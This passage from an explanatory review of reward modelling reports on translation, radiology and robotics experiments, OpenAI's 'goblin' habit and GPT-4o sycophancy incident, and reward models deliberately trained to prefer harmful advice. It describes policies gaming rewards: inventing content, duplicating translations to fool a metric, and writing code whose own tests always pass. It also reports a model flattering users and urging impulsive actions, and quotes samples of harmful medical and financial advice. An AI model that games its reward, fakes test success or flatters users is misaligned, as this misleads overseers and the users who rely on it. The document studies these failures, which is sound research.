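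They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks, changing only the source of the reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials:

| Reward | Average rating error | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Human | – | 75% | 90% |

The rating errors come from a separate benchmark of 2,831 robot videos. With 20 trials per result, the difference between RoboReward and human rewards could be chance, but RoboReward's lead over Gemini on the first task is probably too large to be. Better rewards therefore produced much better behaviour from the same robot and algorithm. Lee and colleagues call reward modelling a key bottleneck for training robots in the real world.

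The gold reward was whether the drawer opened, so it could not share the reward model's errors. The reward models also varied widely in accuracy, since the simulations included one with no training in rating robots, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same tasks they used for training. All three conditions make a strong correlation more likely, and language experiments seldom meet all of them. A robot policy that starts at 5% also has far more room to improve than a chatbot that already answers most questions well.

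In medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with a weak and a strong verifier and got a better policy with the strong one. With only two verifiers, we can't tell how outcomes change between those two levels of accuracy. None of the studies in this section trained a medical or legal policy with a series of reward models of increasing accuracy.

Lai and colleagues' closest test of an expert domain is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Their policy scored 60.9 before training and between 57.1 and 60.3 afterwards, depending on which of six judges was used. Nearly all of the average improvement across benchmarks came from those that test general conversation. The result shows that training with a judge can improve a policy's average score while its expert knowledge stays the same or gets slightly worse. It does not rule out that a better judge could help with science, because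 the training prompts were also general.

Greater accuracy could still bring substantial gains in law and medicine, even though nine reward models in RewardBench 2 produced nearly equal results. Those nine had scored 76% to 86% on the original RewardBench, where the task is to choose between two answers. One that scored 68% there raised the policy's average by only 2 points instead of 6. Typical scores on Chinese legal tasks, medical images and spine patients were between 56% and 69%, which suggests that many reward models in specialised fields may not have reached the level above which accuracy seems to matter little. These tests differ in difficulty, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

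The formula for random errors also predicts better outputs from more accurate reward models. Raising accuracy from 56% to 69%, from the level of a typical judge of medical images to that of the best, would raise the share of the possible gain achieved from 19% to 56%. The real benefit could be larger if the additional correct verdicts come from recognising dosing errors, but there might be none if they come from easy pairs while the reward model continues to overrate one dangerous answer.

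## What happened in translation and radiology?

Researchers can check a translation or radiology report by comparing it with a professional's version, scoring it with metrics not used in training, or asking an expert. These checks are independent, so if a policy exploits an error in one, researchers may catch it with another.

### Translation without references

Early experiments with reinforcement learning in translation mostly used rewards such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. Many languages have few of these references. Quality estimation scores a translation without one, so a developer can train the policy on untranslated text.

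In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues used quality-estimation models as rewards in a repeated form of best-of-n. The policy generated eight translations of each sentence and was trained on the one the reward model scored highest. They trained two policies, the general model Llama 2 7B and the translation model NLLB-200-1.3B, each on languages with plenty of data (English, Chinese and German) and, separately, on pairs with less (Ukrainian with English and with Czech). They checked the results independently with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference.

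With COMET-QE-DA as the reward model, three of these four set-ups showed overoptimisation, in which the reward rose while BLEURT fell. For one Chinese phrase, the correct English translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented rules scored 5.60 and a German translation scored 4.58. Such errors were rare at first, but the policy trained on them whenever they were selected, and they could increase sharply late in training.

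The worst case was NLLB on the languages with less data, where average BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4. COMET, which also compares translations with a reference, rose from 71.2 to 73.6. When He and colleagues inspected the outputs, they found many in the wrong language. They suggest that COMET rose anyway because it resembles the reward model. Most open metrics and quality-estimation models learn from the same collection of human ratings, so a second metric may not be an independent check.

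The average hides large differences between language pairs. BLEURT scores rose from 70.2 to 72.5 for English to Ukrainian but fell from 61.5 to 29.7 for Ukrainian to Czech, so a developer who tested only the first pair would have missed the decline.

The repair was to stop the training procedure from selecting translations that were far too long or short for their source, or that a language detector identified as being in the wrong language. With these two rules, NLLB's BLEURT on the same languages rose to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. Only the reward had changed, so the reward was clearly limiting the result in this set-up. The rules made almost no difference for the Llama policy (69.5 with them and 69.6 without), which had not overoptimised on these languages. The rules cannot catch an invented statement of plausible length in the right language, and language detectors are unreliable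 for languages with very little data.

Professional translators compared the Llama policy's translations before and after training with the rules. They judged the trained policy better or equal in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. Many of these cases may have been ties, since BLEURT had risen by at most 0.7 points from English to Chinese with the two main reward models. The translators did not judge the policies that collapsed, so the evidence for the collapse comes from BLEURT and the researchers' own inspection.

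The starting policy also affected the results. He et al. compared a pretrained 600-million-parameter model with a version trained for translation from scratch on 80 million sentence pairs. Training on the reward helped only the pretrained version, and larger pretrained models gained more. COMET-QE-MQM, a version of COMET-QE-DA further trained on detailed error ratings, gave better results than COMET-QE-DA on the languages with more data and worse results on the others.

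### Gaps across a hundred languages

Newer quality-estimation models have similar weaknesses. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to translate between about 100 languages, using MetricX as the reward. MetricX scores range from −25 to 0, and 0 is best.

One test sentence was about Dr Tony Moll's discovery of extremely drug-resistant tuberculosis in KwaZulu-Natal. A Spanish translation scored −3.11 after adding that the bacterium resists most conventional antibiotics and requires specific drugs, neither of which was in the source. A translation into Portuguese instead of Spanish scored −1.85. In another example, the task was to translate an English sentence into Chinese, and an English paraphrase scored −0.66.

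MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it receives all its text as one sequence. A very small policy, with half a billion parameters, exploited this by learning to write its translation twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference and found a perfect match. It did so in every output, but the larger policies did not.

Liu and colleagues added two checks. The first gives the minimum score of −25 to any translation in the wrong language. The second matches words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a match, recall is the share of the source's words that have one, and F1 combines them. For a translation in the right language,

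reward = MetricX score + 20 · F1.

If a ten-word sentence has a ten-word translation with nine matches, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9, and the bonus is 18 points. If the policy appends ten invented words, precision drops to 0.45 and F1 to 0.6, so the bonus falls to 12. The padding would increase the total reward only if MetricX scored the padded version more than 6 points higher.

The second check introduced a new flaw, because a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly. In preliminary experiments, this could lead to translations that mixed two languages, which the language detector often missed. The researchers therefore added a tool that finds and removes foreign passages before the checks run.

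The researchers trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with each version of the reward. The table includes spBLEU, a form of BLEU suited to many languages, and xCOMET, a learned metric. Both compare translations with reference translations. Translations in the wrong language received the minimum xCOMET score. The last two columns cover translation from seven representative languages.

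| Reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX alone | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

With MetricX alone, the policy nearly stopped translating into the requested language. The language check fixed that, but the policy's translations were still too long compared with the reference translations, which averaged 62 tokens. The xCOMET score did not reflect this problem and was even slightly higher than with both checks. The problem was visible in the excess length and in spBLEU, which fell below its starting value.

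Across all 1,414 combinations of source and target language in the main test, the full reward raised spBLEU from 17.3 to 19.5. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, which rated the translations against references on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 57.3 to 67.0. Native speakers compared translations for two of the combinations. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases from Azerbaijani to Portuguese, with 34% tied, and in 51% from English to Kannada, with 39% tied. Only automatic measures support the repair in the other combinations.

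Repairing the reward stopped the collapse, but other limits on performance remained. The 8-billion-parameter policy still scored below NLLB-200-1.3B, a much smaller model built for translation, which reached an spBLEU of 24.3. The two other policies that Liu and colleagues trained gained a point or less.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Rules help against errors that someone has already noticed. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead retrained the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Their task was to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. They had no professional translations, so they used GPT-4o's translations as good examples and those of the untrained policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, as bad ones.

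The reward model told the two apart with 99.5% accuracy, which Li and colleagues attribute to the uniformity of the data. As with the legal pairs, a reward model could also score well by recognising the stronger system's style.

During training, the reward kept rising and the translations stayed a normal length, but GPT-4o's assessment of them improved at first and then worsened. The policy had begun to add content that was not in the source, and the reward model gave these translations higher scores. The original bad examples used to train the reward model came from the untrained policy, so few of them contained added content. Li and colleagues had also set the KL penalty to zero.

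In RIVAL, the current policy translates the training texts again after each round. The reward model then learns to prefer GPT-4o's versions to these new ones, with some older outputs mixed in, and the policy trains on the updated reward. GPT-4o rated the results from 1 to 4:

| Policy | GPT-4o's average rating | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.13 | 64.0 |
| Trained directly on GPT-4o's translations | 3.46 | 65.9 |
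| Original reward model | 3.26 | 65.2 |
| Reward model retrained once | 3.68 | 66.3 |
| Reward model retrained twice | 3.53 | 66.5 |

Reinforcement learning did worse than simple imitation with the original reward model, but better after the reward model was retrained once. After the second retraining, GPT-4o's rating fell while the score from COMETKiwi, a quality-estimation model, kept rising, so it is unclear whether the second round helped.

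GPT-4o is not a fully independent judge here, because it wrote the good examples and its rating instructions included one of its own translations as the reference. Three educated volunteers also rated translations, and their average scores were close to GPT-4o's. This supports using GPT-4o as the judge, but the study does not describe the volunteers as professional translators.

To make training more stable, the team gave the reward model a second task, predicting a translation's BLEU score. They tested this on a standard collection of English and Chinese texts with reference translations. In English-to-Chinese translation without the second task, BLEU fell over three rounds from 33.3 to 30.1, below the untrained policy's 31.5, while COMETKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With the second task, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and COMETKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6. Li and colleagues interpret the drop in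 BLEU as a sign of freer wording that kept the meaning. That is possible, but an invented phrase would also lower BLEU and might not lower COMETKiwi.

### How automatic metrics score a radiology report

A radiology report describes what a scan shows. In the studies below, a policy receives a chest X-ray and writes the report, and the reward compares it with the one a radiologist wrote. Researchers use several metrics for this comparison:

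| Metric | What it measures | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU and GLEU | Shared words and word sequences | A missing "no" costs little |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning, word by word | It is not specific to medicine |
| CheXbert F1 | Agreement on 14 labels that a classifier assigns to each report | The labels do not record which lung is affected |
| RadGraph F1 | Agreement on clinical terms and the relations between them | Grammar hardly matters |
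| RadCliQ | A weighted combination of RadGraph F1, BERTScore, BLEU and similarity in CheXbert's internal representation | Its parts can share an error |
| GREEN | Significant errors and matching findings, as listed by a language model | Longer reports can score higher |

CheXpert F1 uses the same 14 categories as CheXbert F1 but relies on an older labelling program. Radiologists influenced RadCliQ indirectly, because its developers designed its combination of metrics to agree with expert judgements. Lower RadCliQ scores are better, so training uses the negative of the score.

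### A clinical reward that made reports worse

Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, RadVLM, with four different rewards:

| Reward | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 1.14 | 207 |
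| RadGraph F1 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 1.20 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 0.86 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 0.93 | 206 |
| GLEU | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 0.92 | 209 |

Training with the RadGraph reward improved only the RadGraph metric. The policy cut its reports to less than half their original length, and the drop in CheXbert F1 suggests that it left out real findings.

F1 can favour this behaviour when a policy is uncertain. Suppose the radiologist's report contains ten facts, and the policy is certain of three of them. If it includes only those three, F1 is 2 × 3/(3 + 10), or 0.46. If it adds seven guesses that are each right 20% of the time, it gets 4.4 facts right on average, and F1 is about 2 × 4.4/(10 + 10), or 0.44. The policy therefore scores slightly higher by leaving out the other seven facts. Gundersen and colleagues did not test whether this was the cause.

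Surprisingly, the other three rewards raised RadGraph F1 more than the RadGraph reward did. This may be partly because the researchers trained on one version of the metric ("complete") and evaluated with another ("partial"). The policy may have gained more on the version it trained on.

Using RadCliQ as the reward improved every metric, but RadCliQ contains RadGraph F1, BERTScore and a CheXbert measure, so gains on those metrics are weaker evidence of better reports. GREEN is a more independent check, and it rose from 29.1 to 32.7 even though the reports became shorter. Using BERTScore or GLEU as the reward also improved every metric, although neither includes a clinical measure. A clinical reward is therefore not automatically safer than a measure of textual similarity. A very short report loses much of its overlap with the radiologist's wording, so similarity rewards discourage the omissions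 that the RadGraph reward permitted.

The same experiments show how much the starting policy contributes. A general model, Qwen3-VL, scored 21.9 on GREEN, and reinforcement learning with RadCliQ raised this to 25.8. Training on radiology data without reinforcement learning gave 29.1, and combining the two gave 32.7. These results come from automatic metrics, not from radiologists reading the reports.

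### Keyword lists that outscore readable reports

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) illustrates a different weakness of RadGraph F1. Its reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart and intact bones. A readable report with the same content scored 0.500 on RadGraph F1, while a list that began "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no" scored 0.750. BLEU ranked them the other way round, with 0.167 for the readable report and 0.029 for the list.

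The pair illustrates the weakness, but the researchers do not claim that a trained policy produced the list. When they trained a policy on RadGraph F1, the other metrics rose slightly, including CheXpert F1, which went from 0.474 to 0.480. Training on BLEU-4, which counts sequences of up to four words, raised CheXpert F1 to 0.506.

This is much milder than the damage to RadVLM. One possible reason is that Guo and colleagues periodically reset their policy to the version with the best validation score, which was an average of RadGraph F1 and several text metrics. A policy that wrote only keywords would score badly on the text metrics, so the resets would tend to discard it.

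The team chose BLEU-4 as the reward even though it measures only wording. They sampled four reports for each X-ray and compared BLEU-4 with CheXpert F1, which covers 14 findings. Before reinforcement learning, the two metrics agreed on whether a report was above or below the group's average in 75.6% of cases. The same report scored highest on both metrics for 61.9% of X-rays before training and 78.2% after. BLEU-4 was therefore a usable but imperfect guide to the 14 findings.

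### Rewards based on 14 findings

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, training directly on CheXpert F1 made the policy collapse early. They attribute this to how widely the scores varied between reports on the same X-ray. But GRPO, the algorithm they built on, divides by the spread of scores within each group of reports, so wide variation should not by itself produce large updates.

A closely related reward did work in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The first phase of training used CheXbert F1 alone as the reward. The second added a small BLEU-2 term to improve fluency, which CheXbert's 14 labels do not measure.

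Lu and colleagues also changed which words receive credit. GRPO normally gives every word in a report the same advantage, so "there is" gets as much credit as "effusion". Their method gives extra weight to words that distinguish a report from others on the same X-ray or that strongly affect CheXbert's labels. The policy reached a CheXbert F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR, a large public dataset, using only 20% of the training examples. A random 20% had done about as well as the full set, so the number of X-rays was not the main limit on performance.

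CheXbert supplied both the reward and the main test score, and it also helped select the training examples and weight the words. A higher CheXbert F1 is therefore weak evidence of better reports unless a separate measure also improves.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, separated the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. Their clinical reward combined precision, the share of reported findings that were correct, with recall, the share of actual findings that the policy reported. The 14 labels defined what counted as a finding. They changed the algorithm to compare each report with four others for the same X-ray, much as GRPO does.

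| Clinical reward | Group comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.392 | 0.335 | 0.342 |
| Yes | No | 0.590 | 0.330 | 0.423 |
| No | Yes | 0.546 | 0.396 | 0.459 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.505 | 0.656 | 0.571 |

With the clinical reward alone, the policy made fewer false claims but did not find more abnormalities. Changing only the algorithm raised F1 slightly more than changing only the reward, and changing both worked much better than either change alone. The reward was one of two limits here, and improving it helped most once the algorithm had also improved.

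These scores again come from the labels used in training. The team also removed repeated sentences from every report before scoring, so the results do not show how often the policy repeated itself.

In one example, the radiologist had noted an enlarged heart, scoliosis and an old deformity of the left collarbone. Of these, the trained policy reported only the enlarged heart. Scoliosis is not among the 14 labelled findings, so the clinical reward gave no credit for reporting it. The baseline model had also left it out, so training did not cause the omission but failed to correct it. Chen and colleagues list a study with human readers as future work.

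## Can a reward error spread beyond the domain where it arose?

The policies in the translation and radiology experiments each had a single task. A general assistant answers medical, legal and everyday questions with the same parameters, and its developer may use one reward model for all of them. An error can therefore spread through the policy, when a habit learned in one setting appears in others, or through the reward model, when a wrong preference learned in one subject is applied to the rest.

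### A habit that spread through ChatGPT

In late 2025, ChatGPT began to use odd metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, which OpenAI explains in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November, staff found that the use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

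ChatGPT users could choose from several personalities, including "Nerdy". Its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, described a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other responses.

The prompt could explain part of this difference, so the investigators also examined the rewards, including one that encouraged the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to compare outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the audited datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words, though OpenAI does not report how much higher. The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, but the effect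 on the policy would be similar, because training reinforces whatever the high-scoring outputs have in common.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions rose with the prompt, they rose in nearly the same proportion without it. The rates could still differ greatly, since a rise from 1% to 10% of answers with the prompt would be proportionally the same as a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. A parallel rise would be expected if reinforcing an output also reinforces similar outputs elsewhere, and OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training.

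The spread was less even among the models that users received. According to PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which draws on OpenAI's chart, mentions of "goblin" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 3,881% with the Nerdy personality, 737% with Quirky and 265% with Friendly, but fell with Efficient and Professional. The habit therefore seems to have spread most to personalities with a tone similar to Nerdy's, though other differences between the two models may have contributed.

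The habit also entered later training data. Developers often use one model's outputs as examples for further supervised training, so a phrase that a reward has made common can end up among the examples a model learns to imitate. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised data for GPT-5.5. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

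OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, but its mentions of goblins and gremlins rose again compared with GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

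OpenAI audited its own system, and the underlying data are not public. The audit gives good evidence that a reward for one personality changed answers given without that personality. But OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the reward, so the audit cannot separate the reward's effect on the habit from that of the reused outputs. Mentions of goblins are also unusually easy to count, and a tendency to leave out warnings about side effects could spread in the same way but be much harder to trace.

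### When a habit stays where it was learned

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread under controlled conditions. They trained two small language models on example answers containing the word "goblin", always with the same system prompt, then tested them with other prompts.

When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the word in 60.1% of answers with that prompt and in an average of 50.5% with other prompts. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. But when the training prompt described a "Playful Mentor", the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with usage 61.9 percentage points higher than with the others.

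The Playful Mentor sounds much like Nerdy, so this result suggests that habits learned under a distinctive personality do not necessarily spread. OpenAI's models, unlike this one, went through several rounds of training, which may matter. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit with no system prompt, then used other prompts to teach it *sycophancy*, in this case agreeing with users whose solutions were wrong. The earlier training made the sycophancy spread more, reducing the gap between the training prompt and the others from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

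A repeat of the basic experiment with four habits and 15 training prompts produced 120 trained models. A habit tended to stay more local when the training prompt put the model in an internal state far from its usual one. The correlation between this distance and the gap was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. This suggests that a bad habit learned under an ordinary assistant prompt is more likely to spread than one learned under an unusual prompt. But the experiments varied the prompt, not the subject, so they do not show whether a habit learned on medical questions would also appear in legal answers.

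Zhao and colleagues also tested a habit learned from a faulty reward rather than from examples. They trained the Qwen model with GRPO on programming problems, using a grader that accepted any answer whose own test function ran without an error. The policy learned to submit wrong solutions with tests that always passed. It had never done this before training. Afterwards it did so in 49.8% of answers with the training prompt and in 42–55% with three other prompts, including 53.6% with one that explicitly prohibited the trick.

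Penalising changes in how the model answered without a system prompt reduced the cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts. Because the cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, the penalty may have stopped the policy from discovering the trick rather than stopped the trick from spreading.

### A change in the mix of rewards

A reward error can affect every subject if it comes from a signal that the developer applies to all of them. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

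OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In its early assessment, the company said that the changes together had weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

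This can happen even if the main reward is unchanged. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while a reward based on user ratings scores them 0.4 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58, if the ratings have a weight of 20%, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, if they have a weight of 50%. The order changes at 37.5%, so a modest adjustment near that weight could reverse which answer training reinforces. These numbers are illustrative, as OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

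OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, so it was poorly suited to finding an error in those ratings.

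OpenAI wrote this explanation within about a week of the withdrawal and did not report an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. The episode shows that behaviour can shift across a whole product after its rewards change, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison that the new reward caused the shift. It also does not show an error spreading from one field to another, since people can rate ChatGPT's answers on any subject. In medicine, such ratings would have the same weakness as labels from lay annotators.

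### A reward model that learned to prefer harmful advice

Developers often download a reward model instead of training their own, so an error in one model could affect many policies. The makers of Rufus-Air, for example, used Skywork-Reward-V2. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested whether bad training data in one field would change a reward model's preferences in others. Researchers had already seen this kind of spread, known as *emergent misalignment*, in language models trained on insecure code.

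The researchers used two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one based on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. They trained each one further on 1,000 preference pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair contained one answer with sound advice and one with plausible but harmful advice, and the researchers deliberately labelled the harmful answer as better. A language model wrote the pairs, and the two answers in each pair were roughly matched for length and cautious wording.

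In one medical pair, a parent asks about a two-year-old who has just had a first seizure with a fever. Both answers identify a probable febrile seizure, but the sound one says that a doctor must see the child that day, while the harmful one says that urgent care is usually unnecessary. In a financial pair, the harmful answer advises a new employee to give up an employer's pension contributions while paying off a credit card. It claims that a month's interest exceeds a year's contributions, although the interest is about $200 a month and the contributions are worth several thousand dollars a year.

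The test used 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model. Before the extra training, both reward models preferred the sound answer every time. The table shows how often they preferred the harmful answer afterwards:

| Field of the test pairs | Llama, trained on medicine | Llama, trained on finance | Qwen, trained on medicine | Qwen, trained on finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
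| Medicine | 99% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Finance | 83% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Law | 97% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Home safety | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Sports | 95% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| Careers | 86% | 98% | 91% | 98% |
| Technology and security | 86% | 98% | 85% | 89% |
| Relationships | 55% | 90% | 69% | 90% |

The reversal was nearly complete in most fields, including law, which was not in the training data. It was weaker on questions that did not ask for practical advice. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the Llama versions preferred the harmful answer in 17% of pairs after medical training and 37% after financial training. The figures for the Qwen versions were 24% and 51%. The reward models had apparently learned to favour bad advice more than harm in general.

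A standard benchmark would have given little warning. On RewardBench 2, the four altered models lost only 3.1 to 5.3 points overall and 6.6 to 12.2 points on safety. Both altered Llama models still scored higher overall than the original Qwen model, so a developer choosing among these three by overall score would have picked one that preferred harmful advice.

### Reward models compared with language models

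Puri and Prakash also trained the underlying language models on the same pairs. One version learned to imitate the harmful answers, and another used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from both answers. A language model does not return a score, so the researchers counted it as preferring the answer to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. The table shows preference for the harmful answer across all eight fields:

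| Base model and training field | Language model before training | After imitation | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medicine | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama, finance | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | over 95% |
| Qwen, medicine | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, finance | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models changed much more than the language models overall, though not in every field. On relationships, the Llama reward model trained on medicine preferred harmful advice in 55% of pairs, compared with 79% for the language model trained with DPO. The two measures are not equivalent, because a reward model is meant to rank answers, whereas a language model may give a bad answer a fairly high probability and still never write it. When the language models wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, 1.2–8% of the answers were harmful after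 imitation, and none of the 800 answers written after DPO were harmful.

The reward models' internal measurements help explain how the preference spread. Before the extra training, the Llama model scored sound answers an average of 37 points higher than harmful ones. After 10 of 63 training steps, the gap had fallen to 8 or 9 points, and by the end harmful answers scored about 3 points higher. Training first removed most of the difference in scores between sound and harmful advice in every field, and a small further shift then reversed the order.

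This experiment shows that bad labels in one field can corrupt a reward model's scoring in others. Puri and Prakash did not train a policy on the corrupted model, so they did not test whether such a policy would give harmful advice. They also ran most configurations only once, and both reward models came from the same developer.

### How close is this to an ordinary labelling error?

A real medical dataset would not have the harmful answer marked as better in all 1,000 pairs, and random mistakes in a minority of labels would not reverse the ranking of the two answers. The experiment did not test datasets with only 5% or 20% of the labels wrong.

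Puri and Prakash's control condition is closer to an ordinary bias. They trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the more polite one. The polite answers also tended to be longer and less specific. In one pair about afternoon headaches, the polite answer expressed sympathy and suggested water and breaks, but left out the possible causes that the other answer named.

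This training weakened the reward models' preferences without reversing them. The Llama model now preferred harmful advice in 22% of medical pairs, 13% of legal pairs and 9.5% of all pairs. The Qwen model preferred it in 7.3% of all pairs. The researchers trained these versions by adjusting only a small set of added parameters. When they adjusted all of the Llama model's parameters, its figures rose to 40% for medicine, 33% for law and 19% overall.

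The researchers suggest that the harmful answers benefited from being more reassuring and more cautiously worded. If so, a surface cue learned from narrow medical data had carried over to law. The control also reduced the Llama model's average lead for sound answers from 37 points to 3, even though none of its training pairs contained harmful advice. As with the two nearly equal diagnoses, a smaller lead pushes a policy less strongly towards the better answer under a fixed KL penalty.

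But the control was also an extreme case, since every label in it rewarded politeness. In a typical expert dataset, some labels would favour manner and many others accuracy, which could limit or prevent the spread. Neither the two experiments nor OpenAI's two accounts measure how often errors in such a dataset spread to another field.

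## Which repairs work?

One reward error can affect many policies and subjects, so correcting the reward is worth more than correcting individual outputs. Most of the repairs that researchers have tested take little expert time because a language model supplies the subject knowledge. In a specialised field, this reliance on a language model is also their main weakness.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

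Two strong medical answers often meet all the same criteria and tie. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues refine each rubric by comparing such answers:

1. Score a pool of answers from stronger models with the current rubric.
2. Take the two highest-scoring answers and have a language model identify what distinguishes them.
3. Add or rewrite criteria to capture the difference, then repeat with the new rubric.

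One prompt describes a girl with chills, double vision and a congested optic disc. Two answers correctly diagnosed a clot in a large vein behind the eyes, and both earned 18 of 20 points under the original rubric, although only one called for urgent imaging. The refined rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, and that answer scored 25 out of 27 while the other scored 22.

GPT-4.1 wrote and refined the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini applied them during training. The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base, trained on either 5,000 medical prompts or 1,147 finance prompts. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policy's outputs with those of Qwen3-8B, a more extensively trained version of the same model. The researchers also tested the policies on HealthBench and on the finance part of PRBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by professionals.

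| Training | Medical win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 0.172 | 5.8% | 0.174 |
| Imitating strong answers | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% | 0.222 |
| Rubrics written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| Refined on one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
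| Refined on four pairs from varied strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, so the win rates mainly measure how well training passed on GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmarks are a more independent check, and they show smaller but substantial gains. Training with the original rubrics raised the HealthBench score by 0.128, and refinement added another 0.051. On PRBench, the corresponding gains were 0.096 and 0.033.

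Both benchmarks use rubrics, so they could favour a policy that just includes more material. Mahmoud and colleagues saw evidence of this when judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. Here, GPT-4.1 still preferred the policies trained on refined rubrics when it judged without one, so padding is a less likely explanation for the benchmark results.

The rubric format alone brought no advantage. With a conventional reward model trained on GPT-4.1's preferences between the policy's own outputs, the policy scored 0.304 on HealthBench, about the same as with the unrefined rubrics. Adding pairs of answers from a stronger model to the reward model's training data did not change that score, but it raised the win rate from 26.8% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger model's writing.

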